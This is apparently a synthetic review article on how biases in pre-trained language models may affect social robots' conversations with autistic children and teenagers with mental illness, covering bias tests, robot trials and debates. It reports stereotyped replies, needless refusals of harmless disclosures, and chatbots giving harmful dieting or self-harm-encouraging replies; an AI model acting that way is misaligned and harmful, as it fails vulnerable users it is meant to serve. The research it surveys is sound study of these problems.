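# Bias in pre-trained language models and the quality of social robots' conversations with autistic children, teenagers with mental illness and other underrepresented users

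## Social robots, language models and the users in question

A social robot is a physical robot that interacts with people through speech, gaze, gesture or expression. Some are humanoids no taller than a toddler, some look like animals, and some are just an expressive head on a desk. Researchers and a few companies have put them in classrooms, clinics, care homes and living rooms, where they lead exercises, practice conversations with people or keep them company. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots communicate and work together, have long been interested in people who find ordinary conversation hard, of whom autistic children are the best-known example.

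Until a few years ago, social robots mostly spoke lines written in advance. Increasingly, their words come from pre-trained language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which are programs that have learned to predict the next piece of text by training on very large amounts of it. Much of that text comes from the internet and includes its writers' assumptions about autism and depression. Some researchers argue that this worsens the robots' conversations with the people many designers build them for. Others answer that the models serve these people better than the old scripts did, or that the robots' design is the bigger problem. Understanding the dispute requires some idea of how a model's reply reaches a child, what "bias" can mean in that process, and who these users are.

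### From microphone to gesture

Suppose a nine-year-old girl tells a robot about her day at school. A microphone records her voice, and speech recognition turns the recording into text. *Dialogue with Robots* (Kennington, Alikhani and colleagues, 2024) outlines the simplest design, in which the transcript goes to a language model and the model's output becomes the robot's reply. Her tone of voice, hesitations and facial expressions do not reach the model unless another component puts them into words. Newer models can take in sound or images directly, but converting speech to text first is still the usual approach.

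The robot's software puts the transcript into a prompt, which is everything the model receives for that turn. A prompt usually opens with a system prompt, which contains the designer's standing instructions about the role to play, the length of replies, the topics to avoid and often the person the robot is talking to. The conversation so far comes next. Depending on the robot, the prompt may also include notes from earlier sessions or a line from the camera software reporting that the girl has looked away.

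The language model then produces a reply, speech synthesis turns it into sound, and the robot must move to match. Some systems have the model choose a nod or smile along with the words, while others save time by using fixed rules to choose the gesture. Software also has to judge when the user has finished speaking. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the unsolved problems, because robots still cannot match the way people negotiate turns with gaze, fillers and tiny pauses. A child who thinks for four seconds before answering may lose her turn before the language model receives any of her words.

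An early example connected the model GPT-3 to Google's speech recognition and to the built-in voice of NAO and Pepper, two humanoid robots widely used in HRI research. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Atuhurra, 2024) describes this system and explains what such a model replaces. In older robots, an intent classifier sorted the transcript into one of a limited set of things a user might want, and a dialogue manager then picked the next line, often by fixed rules. In other studies, a hidden person chose the lines, a method called Wizard of Oz. A language model does these jobs and can also respond to things nobody planned for.

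Designers give up some control when they build a social robot on a pre-trained language model. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) point out in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* that the makers of earlier adaptive robots tuned them on small groups of participants whose characteristics they knew. Designers cannot do this with an internet-scale collection of text.

Wang and colleagues recently counted studies of robots that use language models. Their searches, the main one in July 2025, returned 904 records, from which they kept 86 studies that used a language model with a physical or simulated robot and examined its interaction with people. Most date from 2024 and 2025, and humanoids were the most common type of robot. They excluded workshop papers and short late-breaking reports, where a lot of new robot work first appears, so the real number is surely higher.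 Not all of these robots speak unsupervised. In at least one study, an experimenter could approve each reply before the robot said it. Wang and colleagues do not estimate what share of all social robots, in laboratories or in homes, runs on a language model, so their evidence shows little more than that such robots are common in new research and that their use there is growing fast.

### What the model has learned

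Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which the model receives passages with words missing or the end cut off and guesses the missing text. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its guesses, to make the right answer more likely. This cycle repeats over an enormous amount of text. The model learns grammar and facts this way, but also associations. If writers mostly mention autism alongside boys, trains and worried parents, the model becomes more likely to produce those words whenever autism comes up, even though nobody decided that it should. *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models* (K, Gangan and colleagues, 2022) recounts a well-known experiment in which GPT-3 received the opening of a sentence about two Muslims walking into a place and completed it with armed attacks.

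A model fresh from pre-training only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with suitable answers, which is called instruction tuning, and often on people's ratings of its replies. Safety tuning is later training that teaches a model to refuse or soften certain answers, for example about self-harm or medication. This matters a good deal for a robot that talks with depressed teenagers, because they may want to talk about these subjects.

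Robot researchers seldom do any of this training themselves. According to *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students*, humanoid social robots mostly use large language models without changing their weights. Designers therefore control the robot's behavior mainly through the system prompt.

Information about a user's group can enter at several points along this path. Some is in the pre-training text, and some is in the tuning data, because the people who wrote or rated the answers had their own ideas of what a friendly or clear reply sounds like. A designer or carer can write it into the system prompt ("the user is a nine-year-old autistic boy"), or the user can say it aloud. Either counts as a disclosure, a statement that tells the model about a user's diagnosis or identity. Other input can suggest the group without naming it, such as a mention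 of a special school or a camera note that the child avoids eye contact.

K and colleagues add that a learning algorithm can amplify a bias already in the data, and that bias can arise when people use a system for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The second problem could plausibly occur when a therapy robot for small children uses a general-purpose chat model.

### Three things called bias

People who argue about biased robots often mean different things by "biased", and three of those meanings are worth distinguishing. The examples here are invented.

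Stereotyped content is the most familiar form of bias. Stereotyping means treating a person according to a general belief about a group instead of what one knows about that person. For example, a boy might tell the robot that he loves dancing, and the robot, whose prompt mentions his autism, might suggest talking about trains.

A quality-of-service gap is a difference in how well the same system works for different groups. For example, a robot might converse smoothly with most of a class but keep talking over the two children who need longer to answer.

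Coverage of a group is thin when the training text contains little by or about that group, or little of the kind that would help. For example, a sixteen-year-old might ask what the first night on a psychiatric ward is like and get an answer from the robot that could have come from a hospital leaflet.

Quality gaps, stereotypes and thin coverage in the training text need not occur together. Speech recognition that garbles a child's words creates a quality gap without any stereotype. A flattering stereotype, such as the idea that autistic people are brilliant at maths, is still a stereotype even if the conversation goes well. Thin coverage harms a conversation only if it affects what the robot says, and a good prompt may make up for some of it. Adding more text does not help if it repeats the same clichés.

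Stereotyping and quality-of-service gaps also require different evidence. Researchers can look for stereotyping with a paired-prompt test, in which they send a model the same request with and without a disclosure and compare the answers. This test doesn't require a robot or users. A quality-of-service gap is harder to establish because people from both groups being compared eventually have to use the system.

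Researchers came late to studying disability bias in language models. In 2022, K and colleagues compiled a table of bias studies in which about three dozen works concern gender, three concern disability and three concern age. The table predates ChatGPT, but it gives an idea of the field's early focus.

### Autistic children, teenagers and their robots

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and often comes with intense interests, a need for routine and unusual sensitivity to sound, light or touch. It varies widely from person to person. Some autistic people speak fluently and at length, while others use few words or none.

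Work on robots for autistic people goes back to 2001. *Robots for Autism Therapy*, a narrative review by Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati, covers 304 studies up to 2024, mainly with children. A common rationale is that a robot behaves more predictably than a person and has a simpler face. Kaspar, from the University of Hertfordshire, is a child-sized, doll-like robot with deliberately plain features. NAO, a walking humanoid just under 60 centimetres tall, is a general research robot that autism researchers adopted. The company LuxAI makes QTrobot, a tabletop humanoid with a screen for a face, and markets it for teaching autistic children.

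Early sessions were short, highly structured and held in laboratories or clinics. A child might copy a gesture, take a turn in a game or name an emotion. The robot needs few words in such sessions, and a designer can write them all. Later studies moved towards homes and other everyday settings, lasted days or weeks, and used robots that ran more on their own. Ramnauth and colleagues still consider the evidence for lasting, general benefits limited.

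The evidence on short-term effects is better. HealthDay's *Robot-Assisted Therapy Beneficial for Children With Autism* (2026) describes two randomised trials, with 69 and 63 young autistic children. In the clinic trial, twelve sessions with a robot gave results equivalent to conventional treatment. Critics object that researchers too often build such robots without involving autistic people.

Social robots have a much shorter record in teenagers' mental health. The main project covered here is EMAR, the Ecological Momentary Assessment Robot, which a University of Washington team designed to stand in schools, ask students about their stress and offer small exercises to relieve it. The university's *Project EMAR works to improve adolescent mental health* (2021) explains that depression and anxiety among teenagers were rising and Seattle's schools had too little individual help to offer. In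 *NRI:INT Design and Development of a Social Robot*, Björling, Çakmak and colleagues report 15 studies involving 11 Seattle-area high schools and more than 400 teenagers, who worked with the team as co-designers, co-researchers and robot operators. The teenagers joined as students, not patients, so EMAR provides more evidence about stressed teenagers than about those with a diagnosed mental illness. In *Teen-Robot Interaction*, which covers an early pilot with a rough prototype, Björling, Rose and Ren wrote that hardly anyone had studied how teenagers interact with robots.

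Robots for these users and similar groups have begun to use language models. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* presents one for parents and neurodivergent children, a group that includes autistic children. Ramnauth (2025), in *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Regulation Therapy*, used a language model in a robot that practises small talk with autistic adults at home. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, worked with university students, most of them presumably a little older than the teenagers this report considers. Papakostas, Voultsiou and colleagues (2025) found very little research using language-model robots in special education.

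### Often studied, thinly represented

HRI researchers study some of these groups more than others. Atuhurra reviewed more than 250 papers from the field's main conference, published from 2020 to 2023, and calls autism a major topic within children's healthcare, which is only one part of the field. Most of the studies recruit adults, and fewer include children. The review cites three papers for autism among children and one for anxiety and depression, a study that used a robot to calm children during vaccinations. EMAR appears only as a prototype for adults with mild cognitive impairment.

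Autism accounts for a larger share of longer studies. Ramnauth reviewed 120 studies of long-term interaction, and the review's percentages imply that about 20 concerned autism. Only two focused on teenagers, and in both the teenagers were autistic. Only one involved autistic adults, and it was Ramnauth's own. Researchers therefore often study autistic children, but they do not often study teenagers with mental illness.

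Even autistic children may be poorly covered in a model's training text, although the research literature on them is large. A few hundred papers are a tiny share of a collection on the scale of the internet. Adults wrote those papers, and many use the vocabulary of therapy, such as "deficits", "interventions" and "target behaviours". The children's own words usually stay on session recordings that researchers have promised to protect. Young children write little online, and children who do not speak may write less still. A teenager in a depressive episode may write a great deal, but much of it in private messages. The text about these groups comes largely from parents, clinicians, charities and novelists. More research on a group can therefore add text about its members without adding anything they wrote or any example of a good conversation with them.

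Plenty of writing about autism exists, but who wrote it is an open question, so the problem may be lopsided coverage more than too little coverage. Doğan and colleagues state that the models behind social robots learn primarily from the behaviour of neurotypical people, meaning those without autism or a similar condition. This is plausible, but theirs is a position paper and they do not measure it. Direct measurement would be difficult because the companies behind the leading models mostly keep their training text private, so outsiders have to infer its contents from the models' answers.

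## The view that model bias makes robot conversations worse

The case against letting a language model write a robot's lines developed in the year after ChatGPT's release. In *Scarecrows in Oz*, Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023) pointed out that researchers could now very quickly get a robot to produce natural-sounding speech, and argued that this ease hides how far such a robot is from being fit for use with people.

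Their central worry is that robots built on a language model would speak in what they call "the white male default voice of the internet", because the model learns the internet's language patterns. People readily attribute a gender or a race to a robot, from its looks or simply because it talks, and HRI research has shown that robots can be persuasive. On this view, biased language that someone might dismiss in a chat window has more influence when a robot says it aloud.

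The designer's loss of control is equally important to the argument. HRI researchers had been moving towards co-design, in which a robot's future users help decide how it behaves. A designer who uses a model to generate the dialogue gives up those decisions and accepts "however text looks on the internet". Scripted robots had many faults, but someone had read every line they could say. Checking a model's replies in advance gives less assurance, because the same model can give different replies to the same prompt, and its behaviour can change between versions in ways that outsiders cannot inspect.

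Williams and colleagues still see a use for language models as "scarecrows", temporary stand-ins for parts of a robot's software that nobody has built properly yet. They consider the risk of hateful output potentially substantial when a model writes free text in direct reply to a user, and minimal or absent when it only translates a task description into formal logic. In *Voice in the Machine*, an August 2023 column, Williams and some of the same colleagues go further and advise robotics researchers not to generate robot speech with large language models at all.

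Part of this argument is out of date, because both papers rely on the models' tendency to state falsehoods fluently, and models have become much more accurate since 2023. The point about the default voice doesn't depend on accuracy, because a fully accurate reply can still be suited to a listener quite unlike the child talking to the robot.

### Where the claim about these users comes from

*Scarecrows in Oz* discusses racism and sexism but mentions neither autistic people nor mental illness. *Voice in the Machine* doesn't mention them either. It brings up children only as users of tutoring robots and, in a passage on privacy, as a vulnerable group. The omission is a little surprising because Brian Scassellati co-wrote both this paper and the review of autism robots described earlier.

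In a 2024 report, Kennington and colleagues state that the biases of pre-trained models "would negatively affect the qualities of the interaction", particularly for the underrepresented groups that HRI research often focuses on, such as autistic children and teenagers with mental illnesses. The claim is one sentence in a list of open questions, in their discussion of models as scarecrows, and they cite no source for it. Their proposals include work on reducing bias but do not mention either group.

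*The State of SLIVAR* (Kennington, 2021), an earlier survey of the same research community's work on spoken interaction with robots and virtual agents, makes no claim about biased models and does not mention autistic children or teenagers with mental illness. It does repeat a 2019 workshop's recommendation that robots adapt to diverse users without needing huge amounts of new data.

The claim probably took its present form around a workshop in April 2023, which the 2024 report summarises. *Scarecrows in Oz* thanks the workshop's attendees, and three of its four authors also signed the report. None of these papers describes an experiment with autistic children or teenagers with mental illness, so the claim is best read as a prediction by people who know the field well. It combines their worries about robots with separate research on how language software treats disability.

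### What the argument needs

Its supporters rarely spell the argument out in full. It needs roughly these premises:

1. The model has learned a skewed picture of the group.
2. The skew survives into what the robot says.
3. The model receives some sign of the user's group, or the user's way of speaking causes trouble by itself.
4. The resulting reply is worse for that user.
5. A robot's physical presence makes the effect stronger than the same words on a screen would.

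A worse conversation requires only the first four. The claim about physical presence is what would make a robot more worrying than a chatbot.

The oldest evidence is of bias in the models themselves. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson and colleagues (2020) tested a tool that rates comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity, mainly to help moderators find abuse. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, but "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.62. They also had BERT, an early pre-trained language model, fill in the blank in simple sentences about people. For most phrases that mentioned a disability, a larger share of its suggestions were negative than for sentences that didn't mention one.

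They then looked for a likely cause in a public collection of online comments. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were labelled toxic, compared with 8% of the whole collection. Words about homelessness, guns and drugs were heavily over-represented in these comments, and "homeless" had a stronger statistical link to them than "treatment" did. The collection covered other types of disability so thinly, with fewer than 100 comments each, that the team left them out.

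For autism, the nearest equivalent is a 2024 study by Sam Brandsen and colleagues, whose abstract Behaviorist Book Club reposted. They measured how strongly 11 language model encoders, which turn words into numbers, associated words for neurodivergent conditions with words for danger, disease and badness. They found generally high levels of bias. Words related to autism were, on average, negatively associated with honesty, although the study counts honesty among autistic strengths.

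Neither study tested a model in conversation. Together they make it quite believable that models absorb a skew from text, but later training changes a chat model's output, so the skew needs to be measured again in the models that robots now use.

A model's bias may not appear in what the robot says. Safety tuning can keep a model from expressing a prejudiced association, as can a prompt that restricts it to two sentences about a card game. Evidence that the bias does appear has to come from text that a model writes under a robot's actual instructions. *LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior* (Petrova, 2025) already offers some, describing a study in which models meant to run robots gave harmful responses when they had personal information.

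How a user's group comes to affect a robot's replies is partly a factual question. To answer it, researchers would need records of how often users disclose a diagnosis, what designers put in prompts, and whether ordinary speech reveals the group. A robot could also generate a label by assessing the user. In *Robot-Led Vision Language Model Wellbeing Assessment of Children* (Abbasi, Dogan and colleagues, 2025), a NAO robot showed children pictures and collected the stories they told about them. A model that handles both images and text then assessed the stories using the guidelines of a psychological test, and the team compared its assessments with a psychologist's. The model was moderately reliable on part of the task. The study did not feed these assessments into later prompts, but if a designer did, a child who had disclosed nothing could get replies shaped by a label, possibly a wrong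 one.

Researchers usually take too little care when they infer that a different reply is a worse one. Good conversation depends on recipient design, which means adapting what one says to the person addressed. If a robot changes its reply when a girl says she is autistic, the new reply may be better, for example because it uses the plain, literal sentences she prefers. To show harm, researchers need users' own judgements or an outcome such as whether users understood the reply and wanted to keep talking.

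C4TBH's *Can AI Provide Equitable Mental Health Support* describes Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders that gave harmful dieting advice. Ordinary dieting tips can be dangerous for these users. Tessa adapted too little to them, so a model that ignored everything users disclosed about themselves wouldn't be safe either.

### Four routes to a bad reply

Suppose Leah, an autistic ten-year-old, is talking to a tabletop robot at an after-school club. She says, "I'm autistic. Maya turns eleven on Saturday and she's an axolotl person. What do you get an axolotl person?" A decent reply would suggest a book or a soft toy and perhaps ask how much she can spend. Leah and the replies below are invented to show how each route could work, not to predict how any particular model would respond.

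A user who tells a robot "I'm autistic" may get a stereotyped answer, because those words become part of the prompt and much of the text about autism dwells on difficulties. Suppose Leah, who loves parties, mentions that she is autistic when she asks for help choosing a birthday present. The robot replies that birthday parties can be loud and overwhelming, and that it's fine to bring headphones and leave early, but it doesn't suggest a present. In *On Speakers' Identities, Autism Self-Disclosures and LLM-Powered Robots*, Höhn, Philippy and André (2025) found that disclosures drew stereotyped answers from four models small enough to run on a robot.

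Safety tuning can make the model respond to the same sentence with a refusal. If the model has become cautious about diagnoses, the robot may tell Leah that it can't advise on medical conditions and that she should ask a trusted adult. In the tests by Höhn and colleagues, one refusal read "I cannot write a story that romanticizes or trivializes autism". An adult can rephrase and try again, but a child may conclude that she said something wrong. A separate filter on what users say could do similar harm. With the toxicity tool that Hutchinson and colleagues tested, any cut-off below 0.62 would have blocked a teenager's statement that they are a person with mental illness.

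Even if Leah leaves out her first sentence, she might get a poor reply because the designer has put her diagnosis in the system prompt. Suppose the prompt reads "ten-year-old with autism, deficits in social communication", and the robot treats her question as an exercise and asks her to practise saying "happy birthday" while looking at her friend. She cannot see the prompt, so she cannot tell why the robot turned a question about a present into a lesson. Höhn and colleagues, whose project builds role-play for child-robot interaction, put descriptions of users in system prompts to generate practice conversations at a doctor's surgery and a bakery.

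Unusual wording can cause trouble even without a label. Leah sorts everyone she knows by animal, and "an axolotl person" is her own category. A model trained on few examples of such talk might miss the point and explain that axolotls eat worms. Current models would probably handle this phrase, but they may do worse with a child who speaks in single words or in lines from a favourite film. Speech recognition may also have transcribed "axolotl" wrongly before the model received it. Kennington lists accents, false starts and repetitions among the features that make spoken language hard for robots to process, whoever is speaking.

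*Preliminary results of a therapeutic lab for promoting autonomies in autistic children* (2023) calls for conversational data from autistic children and warns that results could always disappoint if the goal is typical conversation. The warning is useful because it raises the question of whose idea of a good conversation a robot should follow. But the paper also asserts that autistic children take no pleasure in sharing when they talk with others, and use the exchange to get something concrete, such as information. This is a sweeping generalisation about autism, of the kind that can end up in training text.

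These differences affect what researchers can detect and what Leah can do. A paired-prompt test can catch the effects of a disclosure, whoever makes it, but it misses problems caused by a child's wording, because the odd phrase appears in both versions of the prompt. Leah can avoid the talk about headphones and the refusal by keeping her diagnosis to herself, but she would also lose any helpful adaptation, and she can't change the system prompt.

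### What a physical robot adds

To support their claim that robots persuade people, Williams and colleagues cite *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and Kim, 2011). In that study, people were more likely to carry out an unusual request when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on live video.

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments comparing physical robots with virtual agents, and found that robots were more persuasive when they shared the user's space than when they appeared on a screen. People responded no differently to a physical robot shown on a screen than to a virtual character, so being in the same room seems to matter more than having a body. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), another review, adds that a body gives a robot more ways to communicate,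 such as gesture and distance, and can make it seem more trustworthy and helpful.

Robohub describes an experiment by Serena Booth that measured how often people complied when a robot asked them to let it through the door of a building. People on their own let it in on 19% of trials and let it out on 40%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Groups let it in on 71%. Only one of the 108 participants asked whether it had card access. Since people on their own usually did not let the robot in, its requests were far from irresistible. The experiment also had no on-screen version for comparison, so it could not measure how much the robot's physical presence contributed.

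None of these findings is specific to autistic children or teenagers with mental illness, and it isn't obvious which way any difference would go. Autistic children might trust a robot more because it is predictable, or they might feel less social pressure from it. Doing what a robot asks also differs from believing what it implies about you. *Voice in the Machine* suggests a link between the two, in that people may take a robot's weak response to a sexist remark as a sign that the remark was acceptable. By the same reasoning, Leah might take a refusal as a sign that autism is shameful. But if a robot's presence makes a bad reply more influential, it should do the same for a good one.

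Emotional harm is a concern as well as persuasion. Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, notes that users of the companion chatbot Replika have suffered from emotional dependence and replies that encouraged self-harm, and argues that a physical body could make such problems worse. In the study, nine participants each attended three sessions over two weeks to help design a robot and talk with it. This is a reasonable way to find out what worries people, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether the body increased the harm.

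In a direct test, autistic children would hear the same stereotyped reply from either a robot beside them or one on a screen, and researchers would compare what the children took from it. Getting this test approved would be difficult. Höhn and colleagues generated all their dialogues without real users, partly because they thought that exposing people to discriminatory language about neurodivergence could hurt them.

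## The view that language models serve these users better than earlier robots did

If Leah had asked an older robot what to get an axolotl person, it would probably have given a stock line about birthday cake or asked her to repeat herself. People who favour language models for these users can accept that the models absorb clichés about autism and still argue that even a biased model gives Leah a better conversation than the older robot would.

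### Scripts, hidden operators and free replies

Mishra, Welch and Popa (2024), in *Human-mediated Large Language Models for Robotic Intervention in Children with Autism*, argue that a therapy robot with prepared lines is limited to a small, fixed curriculum. A language model can follow the child's own interests, rephrase a question that didn't work and go faster or slower. *ASD-Chat* (2024), which presents a dialogue system for autistic children, also argues that language models can overcome the poor customisation of earlier methods.

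Supporters also point to the amount of practice a model can offer. According to *Designing LLM-simulated Immersive Spaces to Enhance Autistic Children's Social Affordances Understanding* (2025), a model can generate unlimited social scenarios, which matters because autistic children often struggle to carry a skill from one setting to another. This open-ended generation also produces mistakes. Cars in the study's simulation sometimes acted against their stated intentions, so the researchers introduced the children to the idea of "lying cars".

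A hidden operator who types the robot's lines can do much of what a model does. The operator can follow Leah when she changes the subject to axolotls and back, and will usually notice when she is upset. But every session needs a trained operator, so the method stayed mostly in laboratories. Even Doğan and colleagues, who are critical of language models, say that scripted and operator-controlled robots scaled poorly and adapted little.

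The last argument for this view is that a model's training text includes a great deal about autism and mental health. Brown, Muscat and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model*, had experienced evaluators rate a model's answers to 400 questions from parents and carers of autistic children. The evaluators judged the answers safe, empathetic and useful, and in a separate test the model flagged every safeguarding problem. But the questions came from adults, so the ratings don't measure how well the model talks with the children themselves. Lai, Li and colleagues, in *ASD-iLLM*, argue that language models' usual way of talking does not meet the needs of clinical dialogue with autistic children.

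*Pediatric social robotics in ASD*, a September 2026 review, also presents language models as a way to move from scripted dialogue to adaptive explanations, storytelling and role-play. In support, it cites an average gain in communication skills of 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.61). That figure covers robot interventions in general, so it is weak evidence of what a language model adds. The general benefit is also uncertain. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* pooled five trials with 151 autistic children and found an average effect of 0.45 on social communication, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, which is consistent with either harm or a large benefit.

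Scripts also make robots predictable, an advantage that supporters of language models tend to overlook. *Psychological perspectives on robotic assisted pivotal response treatment in autism* compared sessions led by the robot Pepper with sessions led by a human instructor. The children's emotions developed more steadily with Pepper, probably because it was new, consistent and predictable, while the instructor adapted better to each child. A language model makes a robot more like the instructor, better able to adapt but less predictable. A child who likes a robot because it greets her in the same words every day may not welcome the change.

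### Robots tested without their users

Much of the early work behind this view involved no autistic users. Bertacchini, Demarco and colleagues (2023), in *A social robot connected with chatGPT to improve cognitive functioning*, connected ChatGPT to the robot Pepper and described two simulated conversations with an autistic person, which they call toy examples. Mishra and colleagues used GPT-2 and another early model in a robot built to teach children to see a situation from someone else's perspective. They tried it in ten-minute sessions in front of experts, with a researcher playing the child.

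Cho, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Interactive Language Therapy Based on LLM*, instructed a language model to act as a counsellor for autistic adolescents. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists then used a 30-question scorecard to judge simulated sessions. They praised the model's empathy and its handling of changes of subject, but found that some replies lacked depth and personalisation. Cho and colleagues excluded patients from the study for ethical reasons. They published the scorecard without any scores, so readers cannot tell how well the model performed.

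*Echo-Teddy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents only design principles and a first prototype of a robot for autistic students. Work like this establishes that a language model can run on a robot and produce plausible lines, but not how autistic children respond to them. A researcher who plays an autistic child also has to act out some idea of what autistic children are like, and critics argue that such ideas are often wrong.

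### Trials with autistic users

The most relevant trial with autistic teenagers used a computer program and no robot. In a randomised trial, Koegel, Lin and colleagues tested whether practice with a language model would help autistic people aged 11 to 35 who could hold a conversation but had difficulty giving empathetic replies. Behaviorist Book Club summarises the effect as positive and large. This is evidence that a language model can teach autistic people something, but the trial measured changes in how the participants talked. A program could improve someone's empathetic replies while being tedious or patronising, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of the program's own side of the conversation.

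*Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism*, a 2025 review, describes a trial of EMooly, a tablet game in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a personalised social story for each child. Twenty-four autistic children, on average six years old, took part with their caregivers in a single visit. EMooly improved the children's recognition of emotions and did better than a slide deck on usability and overall experience. The slide deck was a weak comparison because it lacked EMooly's animation, games and turn-taking as well as the language model.

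*AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, describes a tougher comparison, in which a GPT-4 chatbot led shared book reading with kindergarteners with ADHD and adjusted its pace to them. These children gained more in vocabulary and in reading characters than children who read with a parent. This supports the claim about pace, although for a different group.

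Some of the most promising work is with people who speak little. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helped minimally verbal autistic children talk with their parents. The parents felt less pressure to lead, and the children enjoyed the conversations more. *As an Autistic Person Myself* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2025) recounts a study in which phrases written by a language model saved time and effort for people who use communication devices, but did not reflect their individual preferences and ways of talking. Both papers also report bias about autism in the models they test.

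Autistic adults also report benefits without any researcher's prompting. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who identified themselves as autistic. The writers used ChatGPT to get started on tasks, to calm down and to translate between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating. One concluded that "either ChatGPT is autistic or I am really AI". This runs against some critics' expectation that autistic users will find the models' default voice alien. Explicit, orderly, patient prose may suit many of them well. However, people who post about ChatGPT are fluent writers who found it worth discussing, and few are likely to be young children.

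The strongest trials of physical robots with autistic children still come from structured therapy. *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* treats the two randomised trials described earlier, in which robots matched conventional treatment, as the strongest. The robots worked on shared attention, imitation and turn-taking, and the second trial needed only five sessions with a portable set-up. A robot can help a child practise all of these skills without being able to chat. A trial of similar size with a language-model robot and autistic children is hard to find.

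### Students under stress

In the most complete trial of a language-model robot for mental health, Kian and colleagues had 38 university students, aged 18 to 27, do exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The trial lasted 15 days at the end of a semester, and daily exercises were compulsory for the first eight. One group worked with Blossom, a small crochet-covered robot that spoke replies from GPT-3.5. Another used the same model as a text chatbot, and a third filled in ordinary CBT worksheets.

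| | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who completed the trial | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Average distress score, day 1 to day 15 (lower is better) | 67.4 to 58.6 | no significant change | 64.1 to 46.3 |
| Compulsory days on which anxiety fell significantly during the session | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Average days of use in the optional week | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

The trial had no scripted robot. The closest equivalent was the worksheets, which had the same fixed questions for everyone. Students who used them had the largest drop in distress over the two weeks, while the robot did better at giving relief within a session. Kian and colleagues tested each group's change in distress separately, so the figures do not establish that the worksheets worked better than the robot. The robot group also began more anxious than the chatbot group (66 versus 47 on the anxiety scale),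 which left it more room to improve. The differences in optional use were not statistically significant.

One result does support this view. Across all the compulsory sessions, the robot and the chatbot did relatively better with students whose anxiety was usually high, while worksheets did relatively better with calmer students. If this held for patients, the people who most need help might gain most from a language model. But the team sensibly excluded anyone with moderately severe or severe depression, because exposing them to an untested system seemed too risky, so the trial does not show how the robot would talk with a severely depressed teenager.

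The students also typed their answers, because Kian and colleagues had tried seven open-source speech recognition packages and all of them performed poorly across the range of accents on campus. Typing solved the problem, but it also removed a likely source of unequal service from the trial.

Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, analysed the transcripts of the 26 students who had used the robot or the chatbot. Between the first day and the last, the share of students' replies that revealed opinions, judgements or emotions rose from 27% to 42% with the robot and fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. Supporters can reasonably read the rise as growing trust in the robot, but a robot may therefore also draw out more of the personal statements that could trigger a stereotyped answer.

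In interviews after the trial, students who had the robot were much less critical of the language model's faults than students who had the chatbot, although both used the same model. The robot group did notice some faults, and one student complained that it "always suggested to calm down". A likeable robot may make people more forgiving of what it says, which complicates any study that relies on asking users whether they were happy.

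Users do not always come to like a robot more over time, either. *Innovative methods in social robot behavior generation* summarises a four-week study in which university students came to see a language-model robot as more lifelike but felt no less uncomfortable with it.

Robots without a language model can also please people. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* added a robot to a three-session online course. Participants stuck with the course better and were more satisfied, but their mood did not measurably improve, possibly because most were fairly well to begin with. *Technology-mediated screening interviews for youth mental health* reports a randomised trial in which the robot Pepper interviewed young people. Pepper's conversation ran on Rasa, a toolkit best known for the older, intent-based kind of chatbot.

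### Autistic workers and a disguised human

The closest comparison of a language model with a hidden human operator used text chatbots rather than a robot. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) asked 11 autistic adults to bring their own questions about communication at work to two chatbots. One was GPT-4, and the other was a graduate student posing as a chatbot, a written version of the Wizard of Oz method. Each participant had four conversations of up to ten minutes and learned only at the end that one of the chatbots was a person.

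Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it 5.75 for helpfulness, compared with 4.2 for the student, and 6.05 for how well it understood them, compared with 4.75. GPT-4's answers were somewhat faster and longer at first, so for the last five participants the researchers delayed its replies and kept them near the student's usual length. Its ratings were still significantly higher.

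Jang and colleagues then showed the transcripts to a counsellor who prepares neurodivergent people for work. She found much of GPT-4's advice close to her own and called one reply "great, actually, perfect". Other advice worried her. GPT-4 told people to be approachable without explaining what that involves, and it tended to predict that a difficult meeting with a manager would go well. It encouraged one participant to embrace her unique qualities, although many autistic people have found that this gets them into trouble at work. Only two participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic. It then gave questionable advice less often, but in one exchange it still suggested disclosing the diagnosis at work, which earlier research had found risky.

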